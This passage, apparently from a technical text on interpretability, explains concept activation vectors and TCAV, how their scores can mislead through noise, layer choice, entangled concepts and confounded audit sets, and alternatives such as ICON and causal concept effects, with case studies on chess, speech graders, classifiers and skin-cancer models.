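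Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, provided a partly independent check. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from four stages of training. He noticed that its handling of material improved first and king safety later, which agrees with the weights. His assessment supports this order of learning, but it cannot show that the network uses the particular vectors the probes found.

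McGrath and colleagues describe their results as correlation, not causation. The 2021 version explains that a causal test would be difficult because an analyst cannot always change one concept without changing another. For example, if a queen is shielding the king, moving it out of danger puts the king in check.

Someone who inherits a finished network could train the same probes if they can read its activations, but following concepts through training requires copies of the network saved along the way. In a later study of AlphaZero, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and taught some to four grandmasters.

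### Speaking tests

Automated graders of spoken English can affect people's jobs and immigration applications, so it matters whether they respond to a speaker's background. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined two such graders. One uses the language model BERT and receives only a transcript. The other uses the speech model Whisper and receives the audio as well. The researchers analysed a copy of the Whisper grader that someone else had trained.

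Their main dataset had 1,657 training speakers, with examiners' scores from 0 to 6 and information on gender, age and first language. Each concept divided the speakers into two groups, such as Dutch and non-Dutch speakers. For each concept, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier separated the groups and whether the CAV $v$ pointed in a direction that would change the predicted score. For the second measure, they averaged over $N$ speakers:

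$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{v\cdot g_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of speaker $i$'s predicted score. A value of 1 means no sensitivity to the concept, a value below 1 means the concept raises the score, and a value above 1 means the concept lowers it. The table gives results for BERT's last hidden layer and for the input to the final part of the Whisper grader. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

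| Concept | Gap in examiners' scores | BERT accuracy | BERT sensitivity | Whisper accuracy | Whisper sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least elementary English (A2) | +2.51 | 87.4% | 0.46 | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| Dutch speaker | +0.82 | 65.6% | 0.52 | 88.5% | 0.96 |
| Gujarati speaker | −0.45 | 66.4% | 1.10 | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| Female | 0.00 | 51.8% | 1.11 | 85.0% | 1.02 |

The proficiency concept serves as a check because a good grader should respond to it, and both graders did. Labroo and colleagues conclude that a model can contain information without using it. The Whisper grader's activations distinguished women from men with 85% accuracy, but its scores were almost insensitive to gender.

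The conclusion is plausible, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to. The accuracies were measured on the training speakers, and the Whisper layer has more values (2,048) than there are speakers. Some of the high accuracy could therefore be overfitting, and a vector fitted partly to noise would also have a sensitivity near 1.

Sensitivities are also difficult to compare between layers. In a layer with $d$ values, a random direction typically differs from 1 on this measure by about $1/\sqrt d$. That is 0.02 for the Whisper layer but 0.22 for BERT's last hidden layer, which has only 20 values. BERT's apparent sensitivity of 1.11 to gender differs from 1 by only half that amount. For Dutch speakers, the measure moved from 0.91 in an earlier BERT layer with 600 values to 0.52 in the last one, but both differ from 1 by about twice the typical random difference for their layer.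 This is only a rough guide, because activations do not spread evenly in all directions. Random CAVs, which TCAV's significance test uses, would give a better one.

Even if the model really is sensitive to Dutch speakers, it is not necessarily unfair. Examiners also gave Dutch speakers higher scores, so the CAV may partly represent good English. Comparing Dutch speakers with other speakers who received the same examiner score would help to separate being Dutch from speaking good English.

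Labroo and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second dataset and again found that BERT was more sensitive to proficiency than Whisper. That dataset did not record speakers' first languages, so they could not use it to confirm the results for Dutch or Gujarati speakers. They also learned CAVs from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a longer list of mostly zero values. This made concepts easier to separate but weakened the measured sensitivity, which for Dutch speakers in BERT's last hidden layer went from 0.52 to 0.92.

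The method has passed one test with a known answer. As Labroo and colleagues report, Wei and colleagues deliberately gave an earlier grader a first-language bias, and the method detected it. But that grader used features designed by people and was much simpler than BERT or Whisper.

### Abusive-language classifiers

Some independent checks are easier with text classifiers, because researchers can write sentences that contain the same concept but should receive different labels. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) used this approach to test whether three publicly available classifiers treated any negative description of a protected group as abuse, even in a sentence that objects to such descriptions.

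The independent check used 140 hateful sentences and 140 that denounced hate, such as one telling people to stop calling a group disgusting. Each classifier's score was its error rate, averaged over every possible threshold for labelling a sentence abusive. Two classifiers scored 0.40 and 0.41, and the third, TweetEval, scored 0.50. A classifier that gave every sentence the same label would also score 0.50 on a balanced set.

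For TCAV, the researchers generated concept examples by putting group names and negative emotion words into a template. Besides the usual score, they divided the sum of the positive sensitivities by the number of inputs to measure the size of the effect. They report that the concept measures led to similar conclusions about which classifiers relied too heavily on negative emotion. This check is better than agreement with intuition because it used the classifiers' actual behaviour. But with only three classifiers, random guessing would identify the worst one a third of the time.

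*Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) had already found a related problem in a toxic-language classifier, whose sensitivity to mentions of gay people, Black people and Muslims stayed high even when the sentiment was positive.

### Vision-language models

An analyst can use the probability of a particular answer when a model that answers questions about pictures has no fixed list of classes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes both images and text. The study replaced hand-picked concept examples with scores from another model, CLIP, for how well each image matched thousands of words. The researchers then fitted a CAV for each word and averaged, over the images, how sensitive the answer's log-probability was to that CAV.

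One study tested concept sensitivity on artificial pictures with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. The researchers trained copies of OpenFlamingo to depend on each feature to different degrees by varying how often it occurred with a label. They then compared each feature's concept sensitivity with its measured effect on the output. Across 800 combinations of feature and training condition, the correlation was 0.53, so sensitivity accounted for about 28% of the variation in the actual effects.

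The average combines very different results. Six pairs had correlations above 0.6, but the method failed for left against right and top against bottom, where a saliency map would do better. The researchers had also replaced some of the concept words they first expected to use, for example choosing "loops" for empty shapes, so the results may be better than an analyst would get on a new problem.

A harder test used a feature that was correlated with one label in the training data and with the other label in the test images. The concept method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials. A method based only on correlations between features and outputs was correct in 18%, because its results reflected the pattern in the test images. This matters for an inherited model because the user's audit set may contain different patterns from the training data.

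Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Earlier research had found that adding worked examples to a prompt made a commercial model better at recognising cancer on dark skin and worse on light skin. Janizek's team could not access that model's gradients, so they studied a version of OpenFlamingo that behaved similarly.

Two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are kinds of bleeding under the skin. The photographs that best matched both vectors showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. From the scores, the researchers predicted that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" on dark skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on light skin only if it did not. They drew ink marks on generated pictures of skin, and the model responded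 as predicted. The scores alone would have misled a reader because the concept names were wrong, but the matching photographs gave the researchers a hypothesis they could test by changing the input.

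## When TCAV scores mislead and how to check them

In the skin-lesion study, the scores were useful, but two of the concept names attached to them were wrong. A TCAV score can also change because the analyst drew different random examples or used a different layer, and even a consistent score can describe the wrong concept.

### Variation between runs

Each run of TCAV trains a CAV on a new batch of random examples, so the CAV tilts slightly from run to run. In the earlier zebra example, the CAV was (1, 0) and three of the four photographs had positive sensitivity. Suppose another batch of random photographs gives a CAV of (0.995, −0.1), which is less than six degrees away:

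| Activation | Sensitivity with (1, 0) | Sensitivity with (0.995, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1.79 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.80 |
| (4, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| (2, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.70 |

Only one sensitivity changes sign, but the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

A natural response is to use more random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that this does stabilise the CAV. If $\beta_N$ is the vector that logistic regression finds with $N$ random examples, and $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it approaches as $N$ grows, then

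$$\sqrt N\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

The CAV's variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance. The proof keeps the concept examples fixed and assumes that the CAV converges. Experiments on images, text and tables, and on models that combine images with text, showed the same decline.

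The sensitivity of one input is the CAV multiplied by a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. But in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew, which they attribute to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. The sensitivity of the photograph at (4, 0.3) changes sign only if the CAV tilts by more than about four degrees, so with enough random examples its sign would stay the same. A photograph at (4, 0) would have a sensitivity of exactly zero, and the slightest tilt would make it positive or negative. Exact zeros may be rare, but with a few hundred random examples, many inputs can have sensitivities close enough to zero to behave the same way.

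The problem is worst in the layer just before the output, where all inputs can have the same sensitivity to a concept. If the concept has almost no effect there, the sensitivities all change sign together and the score jumps between 0 and 1.

Random examples are also only half of the data behind a CAV. For a CAV computed as a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C}+\frac{\Sigma_R}{n_R}$$

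where $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_R$ describe the spread of the $n_C$ concept examples and $n_R$ random ones. Suppose both sets spread equally and the analyst has 50 of each. Increasing the random examples to 5,000 only halves the variance, because the first term doesn't change. The usual significance test reuses the same concept examples in every run, so the spread of its scores leaves this term out. An analyst can include it by also resampling the concept examples, drawing a new set from them with replacement for each run.

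### Many CAVs or one

For a fixed number of random examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them into several modest batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores. The variance of the average over $s$ independent runs falls as $1/s$. They recommend a single large batch only when the analyst needs a stable CAV, for example to steer a model, rather than a stable score.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend putting all the examples into one CAV even for the score. Their objection to splitting is that smaller batches give noisier CAVs, which pull the average towards 0.5. They model the estimated sensitivity of one input as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The expected vote is then

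$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)\ \text{for one CAV},\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N/s}\;\mu}{\sigma}\right)\ \text{for } s \text{ batches}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If the true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero, the expected vote is 0.98 with one CAV but only 0.74 with ten batches.

A single CAV still has the problem of inputs near zero, so their method, α-TCAV, replaces the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

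$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

$S_i$ is the sensitivity of input $i$, $\tau_i$ is its standard error, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote moves from 0 to 1. With $\kappa=1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior expectation either way. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ batches, and its variance is no higher. For a single input on which the concept has no effect, the variance is about a third lower. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

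To compute $\tau_i$ for a difference-of-means CAV, the analyst takes the dot product of each concept and random activation with the gradient for input $i$, which gives one number per example. If these numbers have variances $s_C^2$ and $s_R^2$ in the concept and random sets, then $\tau_i^2=s_C^2/n_C+s_R^2/n_R$, and $S_i/\tau_i$ is Welch's t-statistic for the difference between the two sets' means.

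In the zebra example, suppose the CAV's second value varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard errors for the four photographs are then 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. With $\kappa=1$ and a CAV of (1, 0), the votes are 1.00, 1.00, 0.77 and 0.01, averaging about 0.69. With the tilted CAV, the third vote falls to 0.40 and the average to 0.60. The tilt changes this score by 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary score.

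Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on a bird classifier with ten visual attributes, ten species and 250 CAVs for each setting. Of the four methods compared, the version that imitates five averaged batches had the lowest variance and the ordinary single-CAV score had the highest. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main gain was a better idea of how much to trust each score.

The two recommendations conflict less in practice than in theory. The calculation against splitting is based on dividing both the concept examples and the random ones among the batches, whereas Kim and colleagues' procedure uses every concept example in every run. Random pictures are usually easy to get, so each run can also have plenty of them. An analyst with standard TCAV software can therefore average many runs without pulling the score much towards 0.5. The gradual vote is more useful when both concept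 and random examples are scarce.

Neither approach corrects a CAV that points in the wrong direction. In the bird experiment, some attributes were more common in certain species, so a CAV could partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with a reference direction that gave each species equal weight. For some of the smoothed methods, the error against that reference grew slightly with more data, because there was less noise to hide the difference in direction.

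### Disagreement between layers

A user wants to know about the whole model, but a CAV describes a direction in one layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can represent the same change. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns an activation $a$ in the earlier layer into one in the later layer. A CAV $v$ in the earlier layer and a CAV $v'$ in the later one are consistent if, for every input,

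$$f(a+v)=f(a)+v'$$

The equation fails even if $f$ only sets negative numbers to zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the result at 0, so no single $v'$ matches both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that the equation can hold only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of $v$, which a trained network is unlikely to compute. In the image classifier ResNet-50, they searched for a later vector that would match a stripes CAV from the layer before, and even the best one left an error.

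The scores can therefore disagree between layers. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a dataset of artificial images containing small objects. They chose each object's colour, shape, texture and position, and decided which combinations defined a class, so they knew which concepts a network had to use to be accurate. In a network trained to recognise solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The concept classifiers were over 93% accurate on held-out images at every layer, so neither result could be discarded for low accuracy. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

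To measure how often layers disagree, they took the share $p$ of layers whose score was above the average for random CAVs and computed $|2p-1|$. This is 1 when all the layers agree, 0.5 when three out of four agree, and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in ResNet-50, but 23% of the results on Elements and 14% of those in ResNet-50 had a value of 0.5 or less.

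TCAV scores from different layers can differ without any being wrong, because each describes a different change to the network. But an analyst who tests five layers and reports only the most striking score can give a false impression of the model.

### Entangled concepts

A CAV is named after the folder of pictures used to train it, but it may also carry information about other concepts. When it does, the concepts are entangled. Nicolson and colleagues produced entanglement deliberately by training networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red, but triangles could also have other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. The cosine similarity between the red and triangle CAVs rose with each version, and in the third the two vectors were almost as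 similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

The scores changed as well. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored highly across several layers in the first version. In the version where only triangles were red, red also scored highly, although colour did not define the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably did not use red and that the score was misleading.

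That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. In this dataset a red object was always a triangle, so a network could reasonably use red as extra evidence for a triangle. Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but red might still have raised the triangle logit. Recolouring a triangle and comparing the logits would show whether it did.

Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's vectors. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarity. Moving an activation towards red therefore also moved it away from blue and green, so a score for red combines all three effects.

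### Location in the image

If most of an analyst's striped objects are on the left of the picture, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". For a convolutional network, Nicolson and colleagues show how to check. The CAV has one value for each position and channel of the layer, so the analyst can put it back into that grid and calculate its length at each position:

$$\lVert v\rVert_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_d v_{ijd}^2}$$

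Positions where this length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the concept sensitivity. The average map was even when the concept examples had stripes all over the image, but when the stripes were only on one side, most of the CAV was on that side too. The average can hide unevenness in individual CAVs, so it helps to look at a few of those as well.

An analyst can also create location-specific CAVs to test whether a model treats a concept differently in different parts of an image. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on the class "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored highly, while the scores for the same concepts on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

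### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to skin cancer classification, following an earlier study by Yan and colleagues that used CAVs for the same task. They adapted ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, along with possible shortcuts (dark corners, dark borders and rulers). They used 70 example images and 30 CAVs for each concept.

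CAVs trained against random images separated the medical concepts with only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The TCAV scores still looked good, because they agreed across layers for many concepts and irregular features scored highly for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. When the researchers replaced the random images with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

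In the new set, the problem was instead that the most similar CAVs often represented opposite concepts. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared when the comparison images were random. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the two concepts shared a comparison set, and they concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

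A shared comparison set would do this because regular and irregular vessels are both visible, while the comparison lesions have no visible vessels. Each CAV may therefore partly represent the presence of visible vessels. A relative CAV, trained to separate irregular vessels from regular ones, would better test whether irregularity matters.

The shortcut concepts were easier to separate, at 80–90% accuracy, but the results were still inconclusive. The ruler score was above the random baseline at one layer and below it at another, although the CAVs at those layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images improved accuracy and made more of the scores significant, but the CAV was still lopsided.

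Plausible results can mislead. In this case, the medical scores agreed across layers and with expert opinion, and an analyst who checked nothing further would have reported that the model reasons like a dermatologist.

### The choice of examples

The comparison images changed the melanoma CAVs because a CAV describes a difference between two sets. A difference-of-means CAV, for example, changes when the average of either set moves. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and argue that earlier work largely overlooked it.

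The zebra example shows how much this can matter. The striped photographs average (3, 1) and the random ones (1, 1). Suppose another analyst collects random photographs from a different source:

| Average of the random photographs | Direction of the CAV | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.75 |
| (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.25 |

Every row uses the same model, zebras and striped photographs. Repeating the runs would not expose the problem, because each analyst would draw every batch from one source and get consistent scores. Because analysts choose where the examples come from, someone could also pick examples that produce the score they want.

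The concept examples matter just as much. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they are trained on different datasets. Stripes on shirts and stripes in drawings may give quite different vectors.

For an inherited model, the best comparison set is usually a sample of the inputs it receives in use, because the question is then how adding the concept to ordinary inputs affects the logit. If the answer changes with another reasonable comparison set, the analyst should report both scores.

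### When the audit set links two features

Even representative examples can give a false result if the concept tends to occur with something the model does use. Suppose a skin-cancer model computes its melanoma logit from two activation values but reads only the first:

$$h(a_1,a_2)=a_1$$

Let $a_1$ measure how irregular the lesion is, and let $a_2$ record whether the photograph contains a ruler. The gradient is (1, 0) for every input, so the ruler has no effect.

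Doctors may be more likely to place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. In the analyst's audit set, photographs with rulers average (2, 2) and the rest average (1, 1). The difference is (1, 1), which gives a unit CAV of about (0.71, 0.71). Taking its dot product with the gradient gives a sensitivity of 0.71 for every photograph, so the TCAV score for rulers is 1. New batches from the same hospital would give nearly the same result, so the score would pass the significance test.

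Now suppose the analyst balances the audit set so that lesions with and without rulers are equally irregular. The averages become (1.5, 2) and (1.5, 1), the CAV becomes (0, 1), and the sensitivity is 0. The formula then gives a score of 0, which a reader could mistake for a negative effect. With real samples, the sensitivity would be slightly positive in some runs and slightly negative in others, so the scores would switch between 1 and 0, average about 0.5, and correctly fail the significance test.

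A fitted classifier can give the same misleading score as a difference of means, even though it can learn that $a_2$ is the better guide to rulers. Suppose that within each of the original groups, $a_1$ has a standard deviation of 1, $a_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two vary independently. Fisher's linear discriminant would then point along (0.04, 1.00), almost exactly the ruler direction, and on normally distributed data it would separate the groups with over 99% accuracy. But the sensitivity would be 0.04 for every photograph, so the score would still be 1. The score counts only signs, so a small component along a feature the model uses is enough to produce it. Here the size of the sensitivity is a better warning, because 0.04 is very small compared with the gradient's length of 1.

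Balancing an audit set requires labels for the features that might be linked to the concept. An analyst who can't collect more photographs can instead compare existing ones that match on those features. For example, for each degree of irregularity, they can subtract the average for photographs without rulers from the average for photographs with rulers, then average the differences. Schnoor and colleagues built their species-balanced reference this way. This method corrects only for the features the analyst chose to match.

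### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose analysing all the labelled concepts together. Their method, ICON, asks how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains once the other concepts and the outcome have had their share. The outcome is the thing the model predicts, such as melanoma. ICON works in three steps:

1. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome, and a weighted sum of the layer's activation values, that vary together as strongly as possible. Remove what this pair explains and repeat. This technique is called partial least squares.
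2. For each pair, add the concepts and the outcome to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Credit each with only the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.
3. Add up each variable's credit over all the pairs.

The results are shares of the layer's variance:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1$$

$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share credited to concept $k$ or to the outcome, and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of them explains.

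Suppose a layer varies in only one direction, which has a correlation of 0.9 with melanoma. Rulers have a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma and are related to the layer only through melanoma, so their correlation with the layer is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On their own, rulers would explain 0.72², or 52%, of the layer's variance. If melanoma enters the regression first, it explains 81%, rulers add nothing, and 19% remains unexplained.

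Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images for which they knew how much each concept affected each layer. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the image, though many were correlated with ones that did. They trained 90 networks and, for each one, gave ICON and seven other methods the same 500 images and 30 concepts. They measured error on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the true shares) to 1 (complete disagreement).

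| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The other methods were linear probes, two versions of TCAV and four standard statistical measures of importance. As the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts increased at least eightfold, while the importance that ICON assigned to them hardly changed.

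The comparison favours ICON in that the true answers were shares of variance, which ICON estimates directly and TCAV doesn't. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors for probes and CAVs partly reflect this difference in scale. A concept can also account for variance in a layer without influencing the output. In the third-last layer, at least 72% of the true importance belonged to concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the prediction. By the final logit, their share had fallen to 1–2%. ICON is therefore most informative about what a model uses when an analyst applies it at the output or follows a concept through several layers.

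A more practical test used a skin-cancer classifier and a fake artifact, the dark outline of a microscope lens. The researchers removed photographs with real lens outlines and trained a clean model on the rest. They then inserted outlines into only the melanoma photographs in the test set, varying the share from 10% to 90%, which produced correlations between the outline and melanoma of 0.30 to 0.94. They used each method to measure how important the outline was to the clean model. ICON always gave the outline less than 1% of the total importance for all concepts and classes in the last two layers. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation, reaching 12%. The TCAV figures stayed high and fluctuated.

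Rane and colleagues describe probes and CAVs as methods that measure whether a layer contains a concept. That is true of probes but not of TCAV, which also uses gradients. Their experiments did include the gradients: both CAV versions used the gradient-based score $q$, rescaled as

$$\frac{|q-0.5|}{0.5}$$

so the false alarms are not simply a result of leaving out the gradient. They are what the ruler example predicts, because an audit set that links the outline to melanoma gives a CAV that partly represents melanoma.

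However, the rescaling may have made TCAV look worse. Close to the output, a single CAV may score 0 or 1 even if the effect is tiny, and the formula turns either score into 1, the highest possible importance. An analyst following Kim and colleagues would also discard concepts that failed the significance test before comparing the rest.

The outline's true importance is also in some doubt. Rane and colleagues take it to be zero because the clean model's training images contained no outlines. But a network can respond to something new, and a dark ring might resemble features it did learn. Adding the outline to photographs and measuring the change in the logit would show whether it had any effect.

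When models did learn the shortcut, ICON detected it. Across ten models trained with the outline on 0–90% of melanomas, the outline's share of the variance explained by the labelled variables at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. ICON also did well on a model that predicts age from brain scans. It attributed about 77% of the variation in the predictions to age and 1% or less to each other concept, while a linear probe ranked employment status highest after age. A separate statistical test found that the predictions depended on three concepts besides age, the same three that ICON ranked next.

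ICON suits an inherited model because it needs activations but not gradients. In the simulation, its error levelled off at about 250 labelled examples. But every example needs a label for every concept, whereas TCAV can use a separate folder of pictures for each concept. ICON also assigns shared variance to whichever variable has the larger weight. If a model relied on rulers, and melanoma had a slightly larger weight, ICON could assign most of the rulers' share to melanoma and miss the shortcut.

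### Other ways to compute the vector

Researchers have also tried to improve the CAV. Pattern CAVs, orthogonalised CAVs and concept activation regions all leave the model's weights unchanged, so the user of an inherited model can try them.

**Pattern CAVs**, which Pahde and colleagues introduced, address noise. A fitted classifier may use values that merely help to cancel noise, which in an earlier example turned a CAV of (1, 0) into (0.86, −0.51). A pattern CAV instead finds the vector $w$ that best reproduces the activations from the concept labels:

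$$\min_{w,b}\sum_i\lVert a_i-t_iw-b\rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of example $i$, $t_i$ is 1 if the example shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't, and $b$ is a constant vector. With these labels, the resulting vector points in the same direction as the difference of means. This fixes the noise problem but not the ruler problem, where the difference of means was (1, 1). In the skin-cancer experiment, Rane and colleagues tested a timestamp that was absent from every model's training data but often appeared with the microscope outline in the test photographs. Pattern CAVs gave the timestamp about 9% of the total importance.

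**Orthogonalised CAVs** address entanglement. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both occur mostly in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train the vectors for several concepts together and penalise them for not being at right angles:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2$$

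$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ is the usual objective, each row of $C$ is a CAV, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the last term sums the squared differences between $CC^\top$ and $I$. On two datasets and two kinds of network, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and still separated their concepts nearly as well as before. If $\alpha$ is too large, the method is likely to return perpendicular vectors that no longer represent the concepts.

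Two CAVs can be perpendicular and still be wrong. In the ruler example, suppose the irregularity CAV is correct at (1, 0) and the ruler CAV is (0.71, 0.71). Turning both by the same amount until they are perpendicular gives (0.92, −0.38) and (0.38, 0.92). The ruler sensitivity falls from 0.71 to 0.38 but stays positive, so the score is still 1. To correct the ruler CAV, the analyst would have to turn it alone and keep the irregularity CAV fixed, which requires knowing which one is right.

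**Concept activation regions**, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, are for concepts that a flat boundary can't separate. For instance, thin and broad stripes might form two clusters with plain photographs between them. A region's curved boundary can enclose both clusters. Regions take longer to compute than ordinary CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that computing time grew with the square of the number of random examples for regions, but in proportion to that number for CAVs. A curved boundary can also capture irregular lesions along with rulers if the two tend to appear together in the audit set.

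Some methods separate concepts inside the model, for example by adding layers during training. These methods change the weights, so only the model's developer can use them.

### A checklist for a TCAV result

1. **Accuracy.** Measure it on held-back examples. If it is close to guessing, don't interpret the score.
2. **Repetition.** Draw new random examples and resample the concept examples. Report the spread of the scores as well as the average.
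3. **Layers.** Test several and report them all, next to the scores of random CAVs.
4. **Related concepts.** Compare the CAV with those of similar and opposite concepts. If opposites look alike, try a relative CAV.
5. **Location.** In a convolutional network, map the CAV's length at each position.
6. **Comparison set.** Try a second reasonable one and see whether the conclusion changes.
7. **Linked features.** Count how often the concept occurs with the class and with other concepts in the audit set. If they are linked, balance the set or compare like with like.
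8. **Size.** Report how large the sensitivities are, since a score of 1 can come from a negligible effect.
9. **Direct test.** Change the concept in the input, or remove it from the activations, and measure what happens to the output.

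## Testing a concept by changing inputs or activations

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a concept, but Madsen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the model uses it. For example, a network that sorts pictures of bars into horizontal and vertical may carry each bar's colour through several layers just because the colour was in the input. To find out whether the network uses the colour, an analyst has to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes.

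Changing a model's inputs or activations to test a concept is called an intervention, and it does not change the weights. A customer of a closed model can change only the inputs, while someone with internal access can also change the activations.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, a paper that Kim co-wrote, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

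$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\mid do(C=1)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\mid do(C=0)\bigr]$$

Here $do(C=1)$ means that the analyst adds the concept to the input rather than selecting inputs that already contain it. In practice, they make two versions of each input, one with the concept and one without, and average the differences in output.

Suppose a skin-cancer model gives these probabilities of melanoma for four photographs. Only A and B had a ruler in them originally, and the analyst has edited rulers out of those two and into the others:

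| Photograph | Without ruler | With ruler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The causal concept effect is 0.02. In the original photographs alone, the average is 0.78 with rulers and 0.25 without, a gap of 0.53. Nearly all of that gap comes from differences between the lesions, because the doctors had put rulers beside the suspicious ones.

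An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If a ruler raised the probability by 0.3 for half the photographs and lowered it by 0.3 for the rest, the causal concept effect would be zero, so the difference for each photograph is worth checking too.

Goyal and colleagues used the coloured bars to compare the causal concept effect with TCAV. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough examples, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction. The causal concept effect was 0, but the TCAV score was 1.0. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red, the network relied on colour. The causal concept effect rose to 0.58, while the TCAV score stayed at 1.0.

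A TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the logit, not by how much, so a score of 1.0 is not an overestimate of 0.58. But a network that used colour and one that ignored it got the same score. Reporting the size of the sensitivities might have revealed the difference.

### Making matched pairs

Anyone with the program that drew a bar can easily recolour it. Goyal and colleagues also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. Many concepts are harder to change. For example, to measure how a doctor's gender affects a classifier, an analyst would need a second photograph showing someone of another gender with the same clothes, pose and surroundings.

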